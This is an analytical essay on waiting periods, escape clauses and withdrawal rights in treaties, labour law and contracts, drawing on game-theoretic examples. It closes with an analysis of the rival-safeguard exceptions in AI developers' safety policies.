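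Bryan's treaties provide little evidence about whether waiting works, because the countries most likely to need them did not join. Bryan listed Germany and Austria-Hungary among the 34 governments that had accepted the plan in principle by 24 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. But according to the Peace Economy Project, they were the only European great powers that never agreed to a treaty. The United States was at war with both by the end of 1917.

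Article 12 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, which took effect in 1920, extended the idea to all the League's members. They agreed to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the decision or report. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last nine months. Like Bryan's treaties, Article 12 postponed war without ruling it out. Many states then renounced war altogether in the Pact of Paris of 1928, and the League asked eleven jurists to work out how to bring the Covenant into line with the Pact. Article 12 didn't stop a government that had already decided to fight. In October 1935, the Council found that Italy had disregarded the article by going to war in Ethiopia.

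### Eighty days before a strike

There is more evidence from US labour disputes. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president can seek to suspend a strike or lockout that threatens the nation's health or safety. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969) describes the procedure:

1. The president appoints a board to investigate the dispute and report on it.
2. The attorney general asks a federal court for an injunction, which can last 80 days.
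3. If the two sides haven't settled after 60 days, the board reports the employer's final offer, and the workers vote on it within 15 days.
4. The injunction ends, and the workers may strike.

Presidents used the procedure in 29 disputes between 1947 and 1968, and 23 of these involved both a strike and an injunction. The two sides settled 13 of the 23 within the 80 days and 3 later without a further strike. The other 7 ended only after workers struck again when the injunction was over, and 6 of those were at Atlantic and Gulf Coast ports. Later figures are similar. Wiseman (2024), in *Here's how Biden could use a 1947 law*, counts 37 uses in all and cites the Congressional Research Service's finding that the sides worked out their differences about half the time, while nine strikes went ahead.

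These figures don't show how many disputes would have ended without the delay. Workers rejected the employer's final offer in all 12 votes with an official result, which suggests that they didn't become more accommodating as they waited. At the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory in 1948, they rejected it by 771 to 26. The two sides reached an agreement four days after the injunction ended, when the workers were again free to strike.

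The delay may also favour employers. LeRoy and Johnson, in *Death by Lethal Injunction* (2001), argue that these injunctions seriously harmed strong unions in steel, shipping and the ports, and that the union lost ground in bargaining in nearly every case. In the 1959 steel strike, the industry's stocks had fallen from 24.8 million tons to 10 million when a court ordered about 500,000 strikers back to work. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in the Supreme Court, objected that they were returning "on terms dictated by the industry".

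An employer that can rebuild its stocks during an 80-day injunction would lose less from the next strike. Suppose a union and an employer are dividing gains of 100, and a strike would cost each side 30. If they split the benefit of avoiding a strike equally, each gets 50. If new stocks cut the employer's loss from a strike to 10, the same rule gives the employer 60 and the union 40. Like a peace treaty without an arms freeze, an injunction that stops the strike but not the stockpiling lets one side strengthen its position during the wait.

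### Does waiting make people give in?

Bryan expected passions to subside during a delay. Two experiments with the Ultimatum Game tested whether waiting makes people more willing to accept a bad offer.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play in pairs, with one student offering the other a share of €10. Half the responders answered the offer immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. The others spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire between seeing the offer and answering it. The delay greatly increased acceptance of offers of €1 and €2 but made no significant difference to higher ones. It didn't matter whether the questions were about favourite colours, logic puzzles or social justice.

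In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran a larger experiment online, with 1,250 participants and a 24-hour delay. Proposers could offer responders either 5 or 2 of 10 points. Responders answered immediately and learned only afterwards that they could change their answer the next day. Depending on the version, each point was worth either €1 in cash or a lottery ticket with an expected value of €1 and a small chance of winning €500. The lottery was meant to make the stakes feel high.

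After a day, rejections of the low offer fell from 43% to 39% in the cash version, which could easily be chance. In the lottery version, they fell from 28% to 21%, a statistically significant drop. Eleven people there switched from rejecting to accepting, and three did the reverse. Most of the eleven explained that two tickets were better than none. The effect may be smaller than in Maastricht partly because these responders had already given an answer, and people don't like to contradict themselves.

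The earlier formula for unfair demands shows what these changes mean for exploitability, assuming that responders always accept an even split.

| Low offer | A low offer pays if accepted more than | Accepted without delay | Accepted after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1, ten minutes | 56% | 0% | 66% |
| €2, ten minutes | 63% | 16% | 75% |
| €2 in cash, 24 hours | 63% | 57% | 61% |
| 2 lottery tickets, 24 hours | 63% | 72% | 79% |

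Grimm and Mengel calculated that in Maastricht, a ten-minute delay lowered a proposer's best offer from €5 to €1, making the responders exploitable as a group. In the cash version of the online experiment, low offers were almost worthwhile for proposers after the delay. In the lottery version, they were worthwhile even before it.

The delay therefore prevented some conflicts by weakening the responders' deterrent. The proposers in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment couldn't take advantage of this because they didn't know about the second decision. Proposers in Maastricht knew about the delay and offered somewhat less. Public authorities may already exploit the same effect. According to Grimm and Mengel, these authorities often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when nobody can respond until Monday.

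An agent can keep itself from relenting during a waiting period by settling its answer before the wait begins. For example, an agent that accepts an offer of €2 out of €10 with probability 60% could make the random draw as soon as the offer arrives, seal the result, and reveal it a day later. The proposer, who can't see the result, expects only €4.80 from the low offer and can still use the day to replace it with an even split worth €5.

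## Escape clauses and sunset provisions in treaties and contracts

A waiting period delays a commitment or its consequences but excuses nobody from it. The parties to a long-term treaty or contract may also want a way out if keeping it becomes ruinous. Suppose several countries agree to cap their steel tariffs at 5%. They might add any of these four clauses.

| Clause | What it allows | What stays binding |
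|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | A member facing a surge of imports may charge 25% for three years | All its other obligations, and the cap again after three years |
| Withdrawal clause | A member may leave after six months' notice | The cap during those six months; the other members stay bound to one another |
| Sunset clause | The agreement ends after ten years unless members renew it | Everything until then, nothing afterwards |
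| Review clause | Members must meet every five years to consider changes | Everything, unless they agree on a change |

If a treaty has only two members, either can end it by withdrawing. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that members may not leave unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

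Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that in a random sample of international agreements, 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause. Only about 6% have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter of the same book, over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have a fixed term.

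### What an escape should cost

A government that promises low tariffs can't know how hard its steelmakers will press for protection ten years later. If it has also promised to protect voters' jobs, the two commitments may become incompatible. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model an escape clause that lets a government in this position suspend its tariff commitment if it accepts a penalty.

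1. Two governments agree on the price of an escape.
2. Each year, each government learns how much it would gain that year by protecting its industry. It doesn't know its own future gains or what the other would gain.
3. Each government keeps its tariffs low, escapes and pays the price, or breaches the agreement and pays nothing.
4. After an escape, cooperation resumes the next year. After a breach, it ends for good.

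A party gains the same this year whether it uses the escape clause or breaches the agreement. Its choice therefore depends only on whether it would give up more by using the clause than future cooperation is worth, not on the size of the shock.

Suppose that when a government protects an industry, the other country always loses 10, while the protecting government gains 4 in 80% of years, 15 in 15%, and 40 in the remaining 5%. Each government values each year at 90% of the year before. Without an agreement, both protect every year and average −2.55 a year, compared with 0 if neither ever did. A price below 4 is useless because both would still protect every year. The table shows what happens at higher prices.

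| Price | Gain of 4 | Gain of 15 | Gain of 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep | Escape | Escape | Each averages 1.25 a year |
| 20 | Keep | Keep | Escape | Each averages 0.5 a year |
| 30 | Keep | Keep | Breach | The agreement lasts about ten years on average |

Once the price of using the escape clause is above about 25, a government facing a large shock does better by breaching the agreement, which then collapses. An agreement with no escape clause is like one with a very high price, and also collapses at the first large shock.

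The price of using an escape clause also discourages governments from exaggerating their need for it. In Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (2004), as in Rosendorff and Milner's model, only the government itself knows how much political pressure it faces. A government that would gain only 4 from using the clause won't pay 5 for it, however desperate it claims to be. No court has to collect the money, because a government that wants others to keep cooperating has a reason to pay. An international body only needs to tell the other governments that the payment was made.

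Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make the initial agreement easier to reach. James Fearon had argued that the longer an agreement will last, the harder each side will hold out for good terms, since it will have to live with them. An escape clause makes the terms less permanent. However, the model assumes two identical countries, so both want the same penalty for using the clause. If the countries differ, the government that is more vulnerable to lobbying wants a low penalty and the other wants a high one, so they have to bargain over the penalty too.

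### Damages as the price of breaking a contract

In the model, neither country receives the price a government pays to escape. If the other country received it, a price of 5 would give each side an average of 2.25 a year instead of 1.25. A price of 10, which equals the harm, also ensures that a government escapes only when it gains more than its partner loses, however large or frequent the shocks are.

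Contract law often lets a party break a contract if it pays damages. Suppose a seller has agreed to sell a machine for 100 to a buyer who values it at 120, and then a second buyer appears. If the seller breaks the contract, a court will usually order damages that leave the first buyer as well off as if the sale had gone through, which here means 20. The seller therefore gains by breaking the contract only if the second buyer offers more than 120. Lawyers call this an efficient breach, because the machine goes to whoever values it most and the first buyer loses nothing.

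The result depends on courts measuring the loss correctly. If the first buyer can prove a loss of only 10, the seller will break the contract for an offer of 115, and the machine goes to someone who may value it less. Legal costs and delay have the same effect. The parties could write a higher figure into the contract, but courts in common-law countries generally refuse to enforce sums they regard as penalties, which limits how firmly people can bind themselves by contract.

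### Trade safeguards

Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best-known escape clause. It lets a country restrict imports that seriously injure its producers. Originally, the country had to compensate the exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used the clause only 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but had used antidumping rules over 2,000 times since 1970. Antidumping rules allow duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices and require no compensation. The comparison fits the theory that governments prefer escapes with smaller penalties, although the two procedures also differ in what an industry has to prove.

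Governments also avoided compensation and retaliation by pressing exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT rules in 1995, banned such arrangements. It also made Article XIX easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of a safeguard.

The history of compensation fits the theory less well. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites research by Krzysztof Pelc showing that compensation and retaliation came to play a trivial role in safeguards even as governments used the clause more. Governments instead had to show that their circumstances justified an exception, and others could challenge them before the WTO.

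When a trade dispute takes a long time to decide, a government can protect an industry in the meantime without compensating anyone. The United States did this for 21 months with emergency steel tariffs. It imposed them in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after losing the case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

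Governments also have easier ways to escape trade commitments. Since 2018, the United States has justified steel tariffs on grounds of national security, which it says each government may judge for itself. A WTO panel rejected this argument in 2022, and the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case. Other countries have sometimes retaliated with tariffs of their own.

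The time limit on safeguards has been easier to enforce than the requirement to compensate affected exporters, but governments can replace an expiring measure. The European Union's steel safeguard was due to reach the WTO's eight-year limit in June 2026. In October 2025, the European Commission proposed a successor that would cut the tariff-free quota by almost half and double the duty on imports above the quota to 50%.

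### Agreements that expire

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date can make a promise more credible, because a government is more likely to keep terms it can soon renegotiate. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that preserved their dominance, while African countries with growing harvests wanted quotas that could change. Both sides were able to sign because the agreement had a limited term. Members changed the quotas in later agreements, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

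An end date also lowers the stakes of the first bargain. Suppose two exporters are dividing quotas and count each year as worth 90% of the year before. An extra point of quota every year is worth 10 points today if it lasts forever, but 4.1 if it lasts five years. With the end date, each exporter has less reason to risk deadlock by committing to a high demand. The benefit shrinks if both expect the first division to become the starting point for the next.

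Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds that governments choose agreements of limited duration more often when the future is uncertain and less often when such agreements are burdensome. Rosendorff and Milner had expected sunset clauses to be rarer than escape clauses, because renegotiating a whole agreement is more burdensome than suspending part of it. In Koremenos's sample, most agreements have an end date and fewer than a fifth have an escape clause. But the sample doesn't include general trade agreements, which Rosendorff and Milner mainly had in mind.

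The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a trade pact that took effect in July 2020, combines a sunset clause with a review clause. It has a 16-year term, and after six years the governments decide whether to extend it. If all three agree, the end date moves from 2036 to 2042. Otherwise, they hold a review every year until they agree or the term runs out.

On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend the pact. Lawder (2026), in *US declines to extend North American trade deal*, reports that the United States wanted changes to reduce its trade deficits and bring back manufacturing jobs. Mexico's economy minister accepted the annual reviews and said Mexico was in no rush. Ten years' warning has so far prevented a last-minute crisis but not a trade conflict. According to Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, the pact was still in force by November, and the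 United States was charging 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods.

### Exits that each government judges for itself

Some clauses allow exit only in special circumstances but let the departing government decide whether those circumstances exist. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and describe the events, but it doesn't have to convince anyone. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) finds that most arms control agreements work this way.

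The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalty for leaving, but North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal. The deterrent is what other countries may do once they receive the notice. Iranian politicians have debated leaving since Israel and the United States attacked the country's nuclear sites. In September 2026, a member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to leave the treaty. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran would not leave, according to Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian newspaper report. Ardestani thought that Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could harm Iran.

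Later that month, a deputy speaker said parliament would consider the proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In mid-November, a senior lawmaker still called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

Ardestani's argument also implies that notice periods have a weakness, because if a country becomes most vulnerable when it announces its exit, it has a reason to build a weapon secretly first and give notice afterwards. Inspections during membership reduce this danger. Suppliers can also demand the return of nuclear material from a country that leaves, and in 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged them to make this a condition of sale.

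A withdrawal clause constrains members less if it requires them to give reasons but not to get approval. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, a departing member must fully explain its reasons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Their explanations may have been sincere, but they could have left whatever reasons they gave.

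Human rights treaties often let governments suspend some rights in an emergency if they notify the other members. Helfer describes a study of such suspensions from 1976 to 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses, and they usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak, governments that suspended rights generally withheld these details and kept the suspensions in place for years. Notification therefore seems to restrain governments mainly where someone within the country can hold them accountable. An independent reviewer, or an automatic end to each suspension, would depend less on the government's honesty.

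### Threatening to leave

Governments can also use a right to leave as a bargaining tool. Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, not all of which were meant to be permanent. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press them to change, and later rejoined both. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities left the old GATT and joined the WTO. Developing countries then had to accept a package of new obligations to keep their access to US and European markets.

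The side that would lose less if an agreement ended has more leverage, like an employer that has stockpiled before a strike. If a large country would lose 10 and a small one 30, the small country would have to pay the large one 10 for both to benefit equally from keeping the agreement.

Delay weakens the threat. If the loss would begin only in ten years, and both sides value each year at 90% of the year before, the payment falls to about 3.5. With six months' notice, it is about 9.5. Any USMCA member can also withdraw on six months' notice, so the right to withdraw gives a large member much more leverage than the end date in 2036.

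A long notice period protects the weaker side, and so does a ban on leaving in the first few years. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after voters had chosen a president who promised to rejoin. The country was out for 107 days. By Trump's second term, the three-year ban on leaving had expired, so the exit took only a year.

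Governments seem to value the protection that notice periods provide. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that governments are more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods. Many investment treaties go further and protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years after a country leaves.

A notice period works only if each new attempt to withdraw restarts it. In March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that notice after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, North Korea ended the suspension and claimed that only one day of notice remained. A clause cancelling any suspended notice would have required it to wait another three months.

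### Rushes before a deadline

An end date can force a decision that nobody would otherwise make. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and other governments lifted sanctions. Some limits were to end after 10 years and others after 15. The deal also had a "snapback" clause. If any participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one that was party to the deal could restore the sanctions alone.

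The snapback was meant to deter Iran from breaking the nuclear deal, but it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks and full inspections, and then triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected their return as unlawful and treated the Security Council's role as having ended on 18 October.

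A small calculation shows how an expiry date can have this effect. Suppose that restoring sanctions is worth 30 to the Europeans, a new deal is worth 50, and talks have an even chance of success. If the Europeans can still restore sanctions later, waiting is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 30 = 40, so they wait. On the last day, waiting is worth only ½ × 50 = 25, less than the 30 from restoring sanctions, so they restore them even though nothing about Iran or the talks has changed. The pressure would disappear if the deadline moved automatically while talks continued. But Iran might then have to accept the threat of sanctions indefinitely, and it had agreed to the deal partly because the threat would end.

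Withdrawal from the landmine treaty takes effect after six months, but not while the departing country is at war. This keeps members from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to, but it also pushes countries that expect a war to leave before it starts. The five countries that left were at peace. Ukraine was already at war and couldn't leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. An escape clause for invaded countries might have kept more members in, but it would have allowed mines in the wars the treaty was meant to cover.

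Members of an agreement can soften a deadline by deciding on renewal well before the end, as with the USMCA, or by letting different obligations expire at different times. They can also remove the deadline, as the NPT's members did in 1995 when they extended the treaty indefinitely. The NPT's first drafts had no end date, but according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, European allies of the United States insisted on a 25-year term because they worried about their security and economies. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains such terms as a way for members to learn how an agreement divides the gains before they commit for longer.

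### When a rival lacks safeguards

Some AI developers have included a similar escape clause in their safety policies, which describe the safeguards a company will apply once its models reach dangerous levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. The clause applies when a rival lacks comparable safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

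Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a looser exception in 2025, which could apply when a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The third version, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

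An escape clause that lets developers drop a safeguard once a rival skips it could discourage a race. A developer that skips the safeguard to get ahead will gain less if its rivals can soon do the same. If it also fears the shared danger, it may decide that a short lead isn't worth it. But the clause doesn't deter a developer that never intended to use the safeguard, and that developer's choice then frees all the others to skip it too.

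How far safeguards can fall depends on the wording of the escape clause. Suppose two developers have safeguards at level 8 and a third releases a model at level 3. Under OpenAI's condition, the first two may lower theirs to just above 3, but no further. If the clause instead allowed cuts whenever a rival had weaker safeguards, and set no lower limit, each cut could justify a deeper one.

An exception based on what a rival is about to do is riskier, because predictions can be wrong. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to drop its safeguards, and that if either drops its own, the other follows. The chance that both still have their safeguards after three years is 53%. If better checks cut the error rate to 2%, that chance rises to 89%.

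Even an accurate judgement about added risk can be misleading when several companies make it separately. If the first unprotected model creates a 5% risk of disaster and each later one adds 1 percentage point, the next five companies to release one can each call their own contribution small, although together they double the risk to 10%.

These clauses also lack much of what makes an escape clause work in Rosendorff and Milner's model. The developer decides for itself whether the exception applies, as a government does under Article X of the NPT. It has to make a public statement, but it pays no compensation to the people it puts at risk and has no fixed date for restoring its safeguards. An outside evaluator could confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and the exception could lapse after a few months unless the evaluator confirmed this again. The developer would then find it harder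 to use a rival as an excuse, but it could still weaken its safeguards whenever a rival really had done so.
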